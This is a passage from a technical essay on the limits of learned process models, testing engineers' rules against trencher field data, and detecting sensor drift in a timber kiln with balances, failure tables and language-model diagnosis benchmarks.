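At 5 and 25 degrees the model predicts profit exactly, but the slope of its prediction has the wrong sign. At the best setting the model has the correct slope but the wrong curvature, with a valley in predicted profit where the plant's actual profit peaks. An optimiser that starts 35 degrees too high and moves towards higher predicted profit will stop at a false peak near 27 degrees, where the plant earns $228, 24% less than at the best setting.

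A ripple of height h and width L makes the slope wrong by up to 2πh/L and the curvature wrong by up to 4π²h/L². Halving the width leaves the prediction error unchanged but doubles the slope error and quadruples the curvature error. Ordinary training and validation measure only the prediction error.

Accuracy does give some protection if the optimiser searches the whole range. The model can undervalue the best setting by at most $20 and overvalue another by at most $20, so the setting with the highest predicted profit earns at most $40 less than the best one. In this example, it is about 9 degrees from the best setting and earns $8 less. Dake and colleagues scored each of their three starts separately, so their results don't show how much an engineer would save by keeping the one with the highest predicted profit.

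The protection also depends on the profit margin. The vinyl acetate plant takes in about $3,940 a second, so a 1% error in predicted production is worth $39 a second, or 13% of its profit. The hybrids trained on concentrations had a validation error of 2.2%, which would be worth 30% of profit. This comparison is rough because the validation error is an average over all the substances and includes periods when the plant was still settling, but it shows that an error that is small relative to the measurements can equal a large share of the profit. Dake and colleagues consider a 7.4% margin typical of commodity chemicals, so many plants would need comparable accuracy.

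### Related results

Published results on other simulated processes are mixed. Kumar (2023), in *Feedback controller design and process modeling methods using machine learning*, a thesis supervised by Rawlings, compared hybrid and black-box models of a simple reactor. All the models predicted the reactor well, but those built from data in which the input changed every 5 minutes, too quickly for the reactor to settle, got the relationship between settings and profit badly wrong. When Kumar held each input for 90 minutes, the hybrid models came close to the true relationship. The black-box model still had a false optimum, but the average loss was only 0.61% because the searches seldom ended far from the right setting.

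For a harder process, which makes polystyrene, Kumar solved the optimisation for 500 sets of prices. The median loss was 6.4% for a hybrid model that specified which variables each unknown function depended on, and 17.6% for one that did not. Both hybrid models had predicted the plant accurately. The black-box model's loss was 93.7%, but its predictions were visibly poor, so an ordinary validation check would have rejected it.

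Gupta and Zhang (2023), working independently in Minnesota, reached a similar conclusion in *Data-driven decision-focused surrogate modeling*. They trained networks on 3,000 examples of a reactor's rate law and used them to choose the feed temperature. Averaged over five training sets, the recommended temperature was close to the best one, but the individual recommendations varied widely. A simpler algebraic model gave similar recommendations each time, but they were wrong. Agreement between repeated fits, which the vinyl acetate models also showed, is therefore weak evidence that a recommendation is right.

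In a second case, a network of heat exchangers, the learned model was almost perfect, but the optimiser still sometimes chose the wrong setting. The true problem itself has two peaks, and a search that only moves uphill can end on the lower one, even with an exact model. The vinyl acetate plant differs because its true problem has only one peak.

### Testing the decision

Dake and colleagues propose that anyone offering a learned model for real-time optimisation should first show that the method can recover a known optimum. An engineer would take a simulator with a known best setting, generate the kind of data a plant could supply and train the model as usual. The engineer would then run the optimiser on the model from several starting points, enter each recommendation into the simulator and compare the resulting profit with the best possible. Gupta and Zhang use a related measure, the decision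 prediction error, which is the distance between the recommended settings and the best ones. Lost profit is more useful to a plant, because settings far from the best ones may earn almost as much.

The vinyl acetate simulator and its data are public, so others can use them to test their own methods. Mukherjee and Zavala had called the lack of standard benchmarks an obstacle to progress in physics-constrained learning. Failing the test is good evidence against a method, since the simulated conditions are easier than a real plant's. Passing is less informative because the model used in a real plant will have learned from different data about different chemistry, and nobody can repeat the test there because the plant's optimum is unknown.

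The evidence so far comes from one simulated process with one set of prices. Dow, where Bindlish works, paid for the research. Some choices favoured the learned models: the sensors measured every substance, nothing disturbed the plant, and the networks trained on concentrations started with the correct average and spread of the reaction rates. Other choices may have put the learned models at a disadvantage. Dake and colleagues used one network size for each type of model and one sequence of training algorithms, and they did not test soft constraints. The 140 training runs covered six settings, or about two runs for every combination of high and low values. That was enough for the rate-trained networks, but sparse coverage may explain part of the black-box models' larger losses.

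They suggest two remedies but do not test them. One is to require the learned reaction rate to rise with temperature, as the monotonic networks in polymer controllers would. This would remove some false rates, but not necessarily false peaks in profit. In the one-variable example, predicted revenue already rises with temperature everywhere, by between $3.70 and $16.30 per degree, so the model could satisfy such a rule and the optimiser would still choose the wrong operating point. The other remedy is to limit how sharply the network's output can bend. This would reduce the ripple directly, but too strict a limit would also flatten real curves in the kinetics.

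Training on slopes as well as values addresses the problem more directly. *Jacobian-Enhanced Neural Networks* (2024) points out that ordinary training minimises the average prediction error, whereas an optimiser needs slopes that point in the right direction and high accuracy near the optimum. On a standard test function with a long, curved valley, an optimiser using a slope-trained network still got stuck short of the minimum, though less severely than with an ordinary network. Slope data also take more effort to produce, as *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* (2026) notes. On a plant, they would have to come from step tests.

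Gupta and Zhang train the model on decisions instead. They solve the original optimisation problem for a range of conditions and fit a simpler model so that its optimum matches each solution. About 50 solved examples were enough for their reactor. The method needs a trusted model to produce those solutions, so it helps when that model is too slow for daily use, but not when the kinetics are unknown.

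Another approach corrects the model with measurements from the plant while the optimiser is running. Modifier adaptation, which del Rio Chanona and colleagues develop further, measures the slope of the plant's profit at the current setting and corrects the model's slope to match. At 25 degrees in the example, it would add −6.3 to the predicted slope of +1.3 to get the true −5. But the model must also have the right curvature at the optimum. At the best setting both slopes are zero, so there is nothing to correct, and the optimiser would still move away because the model has a local minimum in profit there. Dake and colleagues found that one of their hybrid models had an optimum in a nearly saddle-shaped region, where they expect this kind of correction to fail.

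An optimiser can also treat the model's recommendation as a proposal. Trust-region methods search the model only within a small distance of the current setting, test the setting they find on the real system or a trusted simulator, and keep it only if it performs well enough. They widen the search region after good predictions and shrink it after bad ones. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, measured the value of checking proposals on 117 mathematical test problems. A basic optimiser solved 67 of them to high accuracy. It solved 84 when a neural network proposed extra steps and each was checked against the true function, but only 65 when the network's slopes replaced the optimiser's own estimates without such a check. Slope data mattered here too, since the share of the network's proposals that passed the check fell from 70% to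 15% without them. An established optimiser that used no neural network solved 103, so the network helped only as an addition to a weak method.

Such a check takes one calculation on a mathematical function, but on a plant it requires a slow trial on the process itself, as in Box's evolutionary operation. Small steps limit the harm from a bad proposal, but they can also leave the plant at a local optimum of the real process if a better one lies further away.

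## Testing engineers' own rules against field data

Engineers' rules can also be wrong. A rule that a hotter reactor always yields more can lead an agent past the best temperature, and a mistaken constraint can hide a real link in a causal graph. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (Scaramuzza and Tamburri, June 2026) reports a field study that tested engineers' rules against the records of a machine that buries power cables in the seabed. Only the rules that passed went into a model for warning the machine's operators of trouble.

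### The trencher and its records

The machine is a remotely operated trencher that moves along a cable already lying on the seabed. Jets at the front pump water into the sand until it behaves like a liquid. With most trenchers, the cable then sinks under its own weight, but this one has a guide at the back that pushes the cable down. If the force on the cable exceeds a limit, the guide retracts to avoid damaging the cable. If this leaves the cable too shallow, the crew has to make a costly second pass.

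The model had to predict sudden peaks in the load on the guide, early enough for the crew to react. Because the load rarely reached the retraction limit, Scaramuzza and Tamburri defined a peak statistically, as a reading more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average for the surrounding 10 or 20 minutes, or more than 3 above the average for the previous 30 seconds. They set these thresholds by trial, so a peak in the study is an unusual load but not necessarily a harmful one.

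The 4.4 gigabytes of data covered 42 cables at the German wind farm Kaskasi II, where the seabed is mostly sand, and 11 at South Fork Wind in the United States, where it is harder and more varied. About 650 tags recorded a value every second, but the daily progress reports were much coarser. For one cable, the report listed a trenching period of nearly three hours, but the sensors showed that trenching began many minutes into that period. Scaramuzza and Tamburri therefore used the longest stretch in which the machine kept advancing along the route as the trenching period. They also converted the vertical measurements to common definitions, because some tags gave depth and others elevation.

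### Physical relations and rules of thumb

The study applies relations that follow from geometry directly when preparing the data, but it uses experts' rules of thumb only after they pass a test.

One geometric relation gives the delay between the front and back of the machine. The front jets are about 15 metres ahead of the guide, so at a typical 250 metres an hour the guide reaches the sand they have loosened after

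15 m ÷ 4.17 m/min ≈ 3.6 minutes

Another gives the share of each soil layer along the depth of a tool. For a layer that starts above the tool's tip,

share = (depth of the layer's bottom or the tool's tip, whichever is shallower − depth of the layer's top) ÷ depth of the tool's tip

If the guide reaches 1.5 metres down and new layers start at 0.6 and 1.2 metres, the three layers' shares are 40, 40 and 20%. This arithmetic can't be disproved with load data, but the shares will be wrong if a layer depth is wrong.

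The test for rules of thumb starts with interviews. Four experts named seven influences on the load before anyone fitted a model. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Turn the belief into a number that the records can supply, such as the average change in speed between 60 and 36 seconds ago.
2. Fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of a peak from log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where the x's are these numbers. A positive β means that peaks become more likely as x rises. For example, a β of 0.7 doubles the odds for each unit of x, which raises a 5% probability to about 9.5%.
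3. Fit the model to each cable separately, and again to all the cables so far as each new one is added.
4. Accept the belief only if its coefficient has the expected sign and keeps it from cable to cable.

| Belief: the load rises with | Kaskasi II | South Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper lowering of the cable | Confirmed | Confirmed, stronger |
| Unsteady loads beforehand | Confirmed, less stable | Confirmed, more consistent |
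| Higher speed | Not supported | No result reported |
| Denser or more cohesive soil | Inconsistent | Matters in combination with boulders |
| Boulders | Could not be tested | No consistent effect alone |
| Steering movements | Could not be tested | No result reported |
| Shallower jetting swords | Could not be tested | No result reported |

With the confirmed beliefs included, the model gave up to three minutes' warning and had an AUC of 0.84, meaning it scored a randomly chosen peak higher than a randomly chosen ordinary moment 84% of the time. Each test used a later cable than those in the training data. The model produced about half as many false alarms as one without the experts' knowledge, while catching the same share of peaks. The study doesn't report the false-alarm rate itself, so it is unclear how often the crew would still have to respond to false alarms.

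### A confirmed belief: pushing the cable deeper

To test the belief about depth, Scaramuzza and Tamburri used the change in the guide's elevation from one second to the next:

ΔE(t) = E(t) − E(t − 1)

If the guide moves from 1.40 to 1.42 metres below the seabed, ΔE is −0.02 metres. The coefficient should therefore be negative if the belief is correct. At Kaskasi II, the coefficients for individual cables were all negative, and the combined coefficient became more negative as cables were added.

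The negative coefficient is more convincing because the guide's safety response would push it towards positive values. When the force is too high, the guide retracts, so a high load coincides with a rising guide.

The formula's timing is a weakness because it compares the load with the guide's movement in the same second. A harder push both lowers the guide and registers as load, so part of the link may be a single event recorded by two sensors. The link is good evidence that depth and load go together, but weaker evidence that deepening the trench now causes a peak three minutes later. The other confirmed belief has a similar problem because it uses the variance of the load between 100 and 70 seconds earlier. If a surge lasts longer than that, the variance may come from the start of the same surge.

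### A rejected belief: going faster

The experts also believed that speeding up raises the load, because the jets have less time to loosen each metre of sand. There is a physical basis for this. Ortolani, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Framework for jet trenching performance prediction in cohesionless soils*, describe the usual industry formula for the highest workable speed:

maximum speed × cross-section of the trench = forward water flow ÷ α

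Here α is the volume of water needed to loosen one unit of sand, usually 3 to 5. One of the machines they studied pumps 700 cubic metres an hour. For a trench 0.5 metres wide and 1.8 metres deep, the formula gives a limit of 156 to 259 metres an hour. But on the Viking Link cable between Britain and Denmark, that machine generally ran at 400 to 600. Ortolani and colleagues explain that the formula ignores water pressure, and propose one based on jetting power P in kilowatts:

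maximum speed × cross-section of the trench = a × (P/200)^(2/3)

They chose a range of 150 to 500 for a to cover the results of past projects. At 350 kilowatts, this range gives a limit of between 242 and 807 metres an hour for the same trench.

These formulas are partly physical law and partly rule of thumb. A given flow of water can loosen only a limited amount of sand in an hour, but the values of α and a come from experience. *Modelling the waterjet cable trenching process on sand dunes*, which the field study cites for its burial assessments, also derives a speed limit from physics. The derivation assumes that loosening sand with water takes as much energy as cutting it with a blade.

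At Kaskasi II, Scaramuzza and Tamburri tested the change in speed over the last 3 seconds and the change between 60 and 36 seconds earlier. Both coefficients fluctuated around zero and shrank as data accumulated. Scaramuzza and Tamburri call the belief "refuted" in their text but "Not supported" in their table of results. The table's more cautious wording is better, because the test could easily have missed a real effect.

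Both time windows are too short for the study's own geometry. Sand that the front jets loosened too hastily reaches the guide after about 3.6 minutes, but the windows go back only one minute. The machine would have to travel at 900 metres an hour for the effect to arrive within that time. Jets nearer the guide could act sooner, so the test still had some value, but it left out the delay identified during data preparation. The effect may also appear only near the speed limit. If the crews always stayed well below that limit, the records would show no harm from speeding up, even if higher speeds could cause it.

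The crews' skill may also hide the effect. Scaramuzza and Tamburri suggest that operators speed up only in good conditions, or adjust the jetting pressure first. Suppose that at a steady speed the chance of a peak is 2% in soft ground and 4% in hard ground, and that speeding up doubles both. A crew that always speeds up in soft ground and never in hard ground will record peaks 4% of the time whether it speeds up or not. The coefficient would be zero, even though speeding up doubles the risk in both kinds of ground. Feedback, which reversed the sign of an effect in the distillation column, would here remove the effect from the records. As with the impurity in the frothing reactor, recording the type of ground would help only if the crew sometimes broke its habit.

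*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, proves a general version of this result. Records of circumstances, actions and outcomes are not enough to show whether people acted on information missing from the records. The study concludes that researchers also need to find out how people decide. For the trencher, that means asking the crews when they speed up and what they look at first.

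Records can also suggest a dangerous rule. At South Fork, a layer of very dense sand seemed to make peaks much less likely. Scaramuzza and Tamburri traced this result to overlap between the soil variables and to changes between phases of the work. An agent that relied on the apparent effect would have treated very dense sand as safe.

### What replay can show

Scaramuzza and Tamburri estimate that the model's speed recommendations would have cut non-productive time by 11%. They got this figure by replaying the recommendations against the recorded campaigns, and they call it indicative because they did not run a live trial.

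The records show only what happened at the speed the crew chose. Suppose the trencher was moving at 250 metres an hour and the model recommends 200. The log contains the load at 250, but anyone testing the recommendation has to assume the load at 200. After three minutes, the slower machine would also be 2.5 metres behind its recorded position, in different soil, and the crew might have reacted differently. The study does not explain what response it assumed. Its test had found no consistent effect of speed changes on peaks, so the records provide little basis for estimating how much a different speed would help.

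Slowing down may also cause problems that don't show up in a count of non-productive time. With the machine that Ortolani and colleagues studied, slower trenching at the same jetting power washed more sand out of the trench, which left less cover over the cable.

Replay can work when the original choices were random. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) tested it on Yahoo's front page. The method keeps only the records in which the new algorithm would have chosen the article that the reader actually saw, and averages the readers' responses. These records are a fair sample because the articles were shown at random. However, with K articles to choose from, the method discards all but one in K records.

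A trencher makes a sequence of decisions, and each affects the next. The standard correction multiplies the result of each recorded run by a weight:

weight = product over all decisions of (probability that the new policy takes the recorded action ÷ probability that the old policy took it)

If the crew had slowed down at random in one case out of ten, a run with one such decision would count ten times. A run with five would count 100,000 times, so the estimate would depend on a few rare runs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that most industrial controllers don't choose at random. Whenever the new policy differs from such a controller, the weight is zero and the records contain no information about the result. The method also assumes that the equipment has not changed since the records were made.

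A live trial avoids these problems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) compared a learned controller with the existing one for three months at each of two cooling plants. The two controllers alternated daily. The analysis left out the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Unlike the trencher's 11%, these figures come from equipment that ran at the recommended settings.

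### Settling a conflict between an engineer and a dataset

When records contradict a definition or a conservation law, the data or the calculation is wrong. If soil shares add up to 110%, for instance, a layer depth is wrong. But records sometimes show that a rule of thumb applies more narrowly than engineers thought. Earlier experience suggested that trenching is slower in denser sand, but some of the fastest progress on Viking Link was in the densest soil. Ortolani and colleagues suggest that the old rule came from machines with weak jets.

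Records count against a rule only if they could have revealed the effect the rule describes. The suspected cause has to vary, and the analysis has to allow for the right delay between cause and effect. In Luo and colleagues' work, the existing controller hardly ever changed some settings, so the models learned to ignore them and still predicted well. The engineers used expert knowledge and past data to work out how much energy use should change when, say, a chiller's temperature setpoint moved by half a degree Fahrenheit. They then checked each model against that figure instead of concluding that the settings had no effect.

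Agreement across many cables is better evidence than a good fit on one. Scaramuzza and Tamburri judged the consistency of the coefficients without a formal test, but a simple one is to count how many have the expected sign. If a belief were false and each cable's coefficient were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 28 of 42 would have the expected sign about 2% of the time. At least 9 of 11, as at South Fork, would have it about 3% of the time. Such a result is weaker evidence if it came from a search, because an analyst who tries ten unrelated combinations of soil and boulders has more than a one in four chance of finding one that passes by luck. The combined effect of boulders and dense soil at South Fork came from such a search, so it needs confirmation at another site. A habit shared by every crew could also produce perfect agreement, even if the belief is false.

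Deliberately varying the speed, much as in Box's evolutionary operation, would answer the question more directly. For each 50-metre stretch, a coin toss could decide between two speeds that the crew considers safe. The analysis would ignore the first 15 metres of each stretch, where the guide is still passing through sand loosened at the previous speed. If peaks occurred in 10% of stretches at the lower speed and 20% at the higher one, about 200 stretches at each speed would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take 20 kilometres of trench, or about 80 hours of work at 250 metres an hour. The crew should be able to refuse a speed but would have to record each refusal, and the result would apply only to ground where the crew accepted both speeds.

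Until someone runs such a trial, the warning model can omit the speed rule, which did not reliably improve its predictions. The rule should still limit any agent that sets the speed, because removing it could damage a cable if the limit is necessary, while keeping it would slow trenching somewhat if it is not.

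## A timber kiln with a drifting moisture sensor

Testing a rule against plant records, as the trencher study did, assumes that the sensors behind those records work. In 2026, the Swedish research institute RISE tested AI agents on a simulated timber kiln, a heated chamber for drying wood, while the kiln's moisture sensor gradually became inaccurate. The agents had to monitor the kiln, diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. According to the Swedish technology news site etn.se, none of the models identified the fault. The false readings led to damaged wood in the simulation, and no alarm went off.

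The news report appears to be the only public account of the test. It omits the names of the models, the tools they had, the actions they could request and the number of runs. It also leaves out the speed and direction of the drift, how a human operator would have done, and how often the agents raised false alarms when the sensor was healthy. RISE ran the test as part of OTTO, a project on connecting industrial control systems to modern IT. The project page from Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), does not mention the kiln. It does list work on AI close to the process and pilots that run until 2029, so more detail may follow.

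The most important omission is the list of tools the agents had. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told etn.se that an agent's tools determine both how good it is, by limiting what it can see, and how dangerous it is, by limiting what it can do. If the agents could read only the moisture sensor, even a perfect reasoner might have missed the fault. We can learn much about the models from the result only if the agents could also read the kiln's humidity, airflow and heating, because then they had evidence of the fault and overlooked it.

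### Why nobody notices a slow drift

A hypothetical kiln shows how such a fault can stay hidden. Moisture content is the mass of water in the wood divided by the mass of the wood when completely dry. The wood starts at 60% moisture content, and the controller adjusts heat and ventilation so that the sensor's reading falls by 0.5 points an hour, reaching 18% after 84 hours. The sensor is correct at first, but its reading drifts upward from the true value by 0.05 points an hour.

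| Hours | Scheduled moisture (%) | Sensor reading (%) | Actual moisture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 28 | 46 | 46 | 44.6 |
| 56 | 32 | 32 | 29.2 |
| 84 | 18 | 18 | 13.8 |

The controller dries the wood 10% faster than planned and leaves its final moisture content 4.2 points too low. Wood that dries too fast or too far can crack and warp. An alarm that compares the reading with the schedule doesn't go off, because the controller keeps the two equal. An alarm for implausible values doesn't go off either, because wood in a kiln can have any moisture content between 18 and 60%. If each reading also has random noise of 0.5 points, the hourly drift is a tenth of the noise. Averaging the readings removes the noise, but the average still matches the schedule. The fault shows only in the heating and ventilation, which are higher than the planned drying rate should need.

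Standard data cleaning doesn't help much either. A common rule discards readings more than three standard deviations from the mean. Lim and colleagues warn that it works poorly when a plant has several operating modes, and suggest that a moving time window may work better. A moving window catches sudden jumps well, but its average follows a slow drift, so it can miss the drift.

RISE proposes giving agents more information about each sensor, including its location, its unit and the values that are reasonable for the process. That would stop an agent from treating 50 °C as alarming in a kiln or normal in a cooling system. But it would not expose the drift in the table, because every reading there is reasonable.

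A second moisture sensor would reveal the drift, unless the same heat and steam make both sensors drift together. Lim and colleagues advise modellers that they probably don't need two redundant temperature sensors as inputs, because every extra input can fail. An engineer can follow that advice by leaving the second sensor out of the model's inputs, and still use it to check the first.

### Checking meters against a balance

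Where there is no spare sensor, a conservation law can link sensors that measure different things, so their readings can be checked against each other. Mass balances constrained a model in the vinyl acetate plant, and here the same kind of equation tests the instruments. Lim and colleagues recommend checking that mass and energy balances close. They also recommend data reconciliation, which adjusts measurements until they satisfy the balance, and gross-error detection, which looks for measurement errors too large to be ordinary noise.

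Suppose a flow of 100 tonnes an hour enters a separator running at a steady level, and meters on the two outlets read 62 and 33. Five tonnes are missing. If each meter has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the errors combine to give the gap a standard deviation of

√(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.73

The gap of 5 is therefore 2.9 standard deviations from zero. If the meters were working properly, a gap this large would occur about 0.4% of the time, so an engineer would suspect a fault.

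Reconciliation finds the three flows that satisfy the balance and differ least from the readings, measured by the sum of squared changes. The solution shares out the gap in proportion to each meter's variance:

change in a reading = gap × (that meter's variance ÷ sum of the variances)

Here each reading changes by a third of the gap, or 1.67. The inlet figure falls to 98.3 and the outlet figures rise to 63.7 and 34.7, which balance apart from rounding. If the inlet meter were less precise, with a standard deviation of 2, its reading would change by two thirds of the gap. The gap would be only 2.0 standard deviations, so the verdict depends on knowing how precise the meters are.

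The calculation cannot identify the bad meter. The readings fit equally well with the inlet meter reading 5 too high, either outlet meter reading 5 too low, or a leak. Reconciling the readings anyway can introduce new errors. If the true flows are 100, 62 and 38, only the meter reading 33 is wrong, but reconciliation moves both correct readings 1.7 away from the truth and removes only a third of the error in the faulty one.

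A second meter on the same outlet would settle the matter. Suppose it reads 38.

| Readings compared | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet 100, product 62, first by-product meter 33 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Second by-product meter 38, first by-product meter 33 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Inlet 100, product 62, second by-product meter 38 | 0 | 0 |

The first by-product meter appears in both comparisons that fail but not in the one that succeeds. A leak upstream of both by-product meters would have left both reading 33.

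Balances are particularly useful for detecting drift because a faulty meter causes a persistent gap, while random errors average out. Over 100 independent readings, the standard deviation of the average gap falls from 1.73 to 0.17, so a bias of 0.5 stands out as clearly as a bias of 5 does in one reading. But a balance misses errors that cancel, such as when the inlet meter and one outlet meter both read 5 too high.

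### Following the water out of the kiln

In a kiln, the water that leaves the wood has to go somewhere, and most of it leaves as vapour in the ventilation air. Suppose the imaginary kiln holds 40,000 kilograms of wood by dry weight. Each point of moisture is then 400 kilograms of water. According to the drifting sensor, the wood loses 0.5 points, or 200 kilograms, an hour. The air gives a separate estimate:

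water removed = flow of dry air × (moisture in the outgoing air − moisture in the incoming air)

If 5,500 kilograms of dry air pass through each hour and each kilogram carries out 0.04 kilograms more water than it brought in, the wood is actually losing 220 kilograms of water an hour, 20 more than the sensor's figure.

A single hour's comparison would not be convincing. If the airflow and humidity measurements are each uncertain by 5%, their product is uncertain by about 7%, or 16 kilograms, so the gap is only 1.3 standard deviations. Averaging reduces random errors but does not correct an airflow meter that always reads high. An engineer can avoid this problem by comparing batches. If the ratio of the two estimates has stayed within 2% over many earlier batches, a 10% shift in the current batch deserves attention even if neither instrument is accurate.

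The kiln's heat use provides another check. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 0.65 kilowatt-hours, so the extra 20 kilograms an hour add 13 kilowatts to the kiln's heating. A cold night might add as much, so the calculation needs to allow for the weather.

As with the separator, the gap does not show which figure is wrong. If someone had entered the dry weight as 40,000 kilograms when the kiln held 44,000, an accurate moisture sensor would produce the same numbers. An operator can find out by cutting a sample from a board, weighing it, drying it completely in an oven and weighing it again. A sample that goes from 1,138 to 1,000 grams had a moisture content of 13.8%.

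### Using failure tables to test a diagnosis

Engineers record what they know about faults in two kinds of study. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the equipment and lists the ways each part can fail, with the causes, effects and signs of each failure. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the process. A team goes through the plant section by section and identifies possible deviations by combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow or temperature. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what protects against it.

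A HAZOP team reviewing the kiln would consider "more drying" and list a moisture sensor that reads too high among the causes and cracked timber among the consequences. It would then find that the alarm on the moisture reading gives no protection, because it relies on the faulty sensor. The team could ask for an independent measurement before the kiln ran.

Software can also use an FMEA table to test an agent's diagnosis. Each row lists which readings should move, in which direction and in what order. The rows below are for the imaginary kiln with its controller on.

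| Failure | Moisture reading | Water leaving in the air | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moisture sensor drifts high | Stays on schedule | High from the start of the drift | Heating also high from then on |
| Moisture sensor drifts low | Stays on schedule | Low from the start of the drift | Heating also low from then on |
| Heater loses power | Lags behind schedule | Falls | Kiln temperature falls first |
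| Vent sticks half shut | Lags behind schedule | Falls | Kiln humidity rises first |
| Dry weight entered too low | Stays on schedule | High from the first hour | Heating also high from the first hour |

The sensor in the imaginary kiln drifts from the first hour, so the drift shows the same signs as a wrong dry weight, and telling them apart requires weighing a sample. If the drift had begun on the second day, we could have told them apart by the timing.

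Suppose a batch is drying slowly and an agent blames the heater. According to the table, the kiln temperature should have dropped before the moisture reading fell behind schedule. If the historian shows a steady temperature, a few lines of code can reject the diagnosis. But the table has to match how the kiln is running. With the controller off and the heating fixed, a sensor that drifts high would also make the reading fall behind schedule, much as a weak heater does.

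Researchers have begun to put such tables into a form that agents can query. *IndustryAssetEQA* (2026) describes a graph that links 63 failure modes to equipment, sensors and maintenance actions, built from ISO-style specifications and expert-curated documents. One of the 63 is "abnormal instrument reading", so an agent that consults the graph can at least consider a faulty sensor as a possible cause. But the graph covers types of equipment, not particular plants, so someone still has to connect "temperature detection" to the right sensor tag and add which way each sign should move and in what order the signs should appear.

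### How well language models know the signs of failure

An agent without a table has to rely on what its model learned in training. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an IBM benchmark, tests this knowledge with 8,296 multiple-choice questions about ten kinds of industrial equipment. Its questions come from tables in ISO documents that mark which measurements can reveal which failures. One table, for example, marks power as a sign of imbalance in a turbine. The model has to pick the sensor for a given failure or the failure for a given sensor.

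The ten best models averaged 53.5% on the 2,667 questions with one right answer. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 60.4%. Random guessing would get about 28%. Three human experts averaged 60.2% on a selection of the questions, and the best of them got 66.2%. Since the experts disagreed with the answer key about 40% of the time, some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible. A sensor can help spot a fault even if it isn't marked for that fault in the ISO table.

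Rewording the questions and relabelling the options lowered the scores of nearly all the top models. Constantinides and colleagues report that o1 scored 44.2% on the changed questions and that Llama 4 Scout fell from 54.0% to 24.1%. Their table of performance drops lists smaller falls, so these figures may count only questions that a model got right in both versions. When they expanded each question to ten options, no model scored above 12%, barely better than chance. The format was part of the problem, because the prompt did not specify that only one option was right. o1 selected extra wrong options in 23.6% of the reworded questions, up from 11.2%. For an engineer, that is a less serious error than missing the right sensor altogether.

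These models are now old, and later work suggests that performance depends on how the questions are asked. *Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows* (2025) reports stable performance on the original and reworded questions when software imposes a fixed structure on the prompts. Letting a model look things up does not reliably help. A search-and-reason agent in IBM's study did not bring the expected improvement, and *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) warns that irrelevant or conflicting information in retrieved text can confuse a model when that text is added to the prompt. Besides identifying the relevant sensor, a diagnosis requires knowing which way its reading should move and when, which the benchmark does not test.

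*Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) came closer to a working diagnosis. It simulates an espresso machine with eight sensors and nine possible faults. An agent sees all the readings, guesses the fault, chooses one action, such as descaling, and picks one sensor to read afterwards. If the guess is wrong, it tries again, up to ten times.

Of 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the first try, getting 61.1% right. Three open-weight models scored between 12.6% and 14.7%, close to the 11% that guessing would give. The models needed two turns or fewer on average to find faults that changed the boiler temperature, but more than four to find scale in the water circuit. To find scale, an agent has to reason that it adds resistance, which reduces the flow and then the volume of coffee. The same kind of causal chain connects a drifting moisture sensor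 to the kiln's heating. Claude 5 Sonnet needed 2.26 turns on average, more than the older Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which needed 1.74.

The kiln problem was harder than the one McCabe and colleagues gave their agents. They told the agents to find a fault, whereas an agent monitoring a kiln has to notice that there is one. They also supplied informative snapshots instead of full time series, because language models can have trouble reasoning about time series, but a drift shows up only over time. And an agent monitoring a kiln isn't told when its diagnosis is wrong, so it can't work through a list of diagnoses by elimination.

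One finding would be useful on a plant. The researchers asked a model the same opening question several times. When its answers varied, it went on to need 4.85 turns on average, compared with 2.46 when they mostly agreed. Software could therefore ask several times and call an engineer if the diagnoses differ. This check would not have helped at RISE if the models all agreed that nothing was wrong.

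A second language model can also review a diagnosis, with mixed results. McCabe and colleagues had a judge model rate the agent's explanation and let the agent revise it, which improved first guesses for two of the three open-weight models. *OperAItor* (2026) tested agents that manage faults in a simulated acetone plant. Without any agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. An agent using the small model Llama 3.2 3B reduced that to 13. Adding a language model to judge its actions raised the number to 15, while fixed rules about which actions were admissible lowered it to 7.

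*ADMITBench* (2026) also requires the record for each proposed action to pass fixed checks on the evidence, the assessment of the hazard, the authority for the action and the predicted physical consequences. If the evidence is a reading from a drifting sensor, the record can be complete and authentic but still wrong, so the evidence check would need a balance or a second instrument to confirm the reading.

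### Predicting failures with physics

Knowledge of how parts fail can also go into the models that predict breakdowns. Bearings are a good example. Each time a ball rolls over a crack in the fixed outer ring, it gives a small knock, and for a simple radial bearing the geometry determines how often:

knocks per second = (number of balls ÷ 2) × turns per second × (1 − ball diameter ÷ pitch diameter)

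The pitch diameter is the diameter of the circle through the centres of the balls. With nine balls, 30 turns a second and a diameter ratio of 0.2, a cracked outer ring gives 108 knocks a second. For a cracked inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus, which gives 162. A model that looks for vibration at these two frequencies does not have to learn them from examples of broken bearings, which are scarce in most plants.

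In *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) reviewed 212 studies that add physical knowledge to such models through the training data, the model's design, the training procedure or a hybrid of physical and learned models. The studies consistently reported better predictions than conventional methods, but researchers who propose a method usually choose what to compare it with, which tends to make the method look better. Most of the studies solved one specific problem, and they concentrated heavily on bearings and lithium-ion batteries, so they are weak evidence about a kiln.

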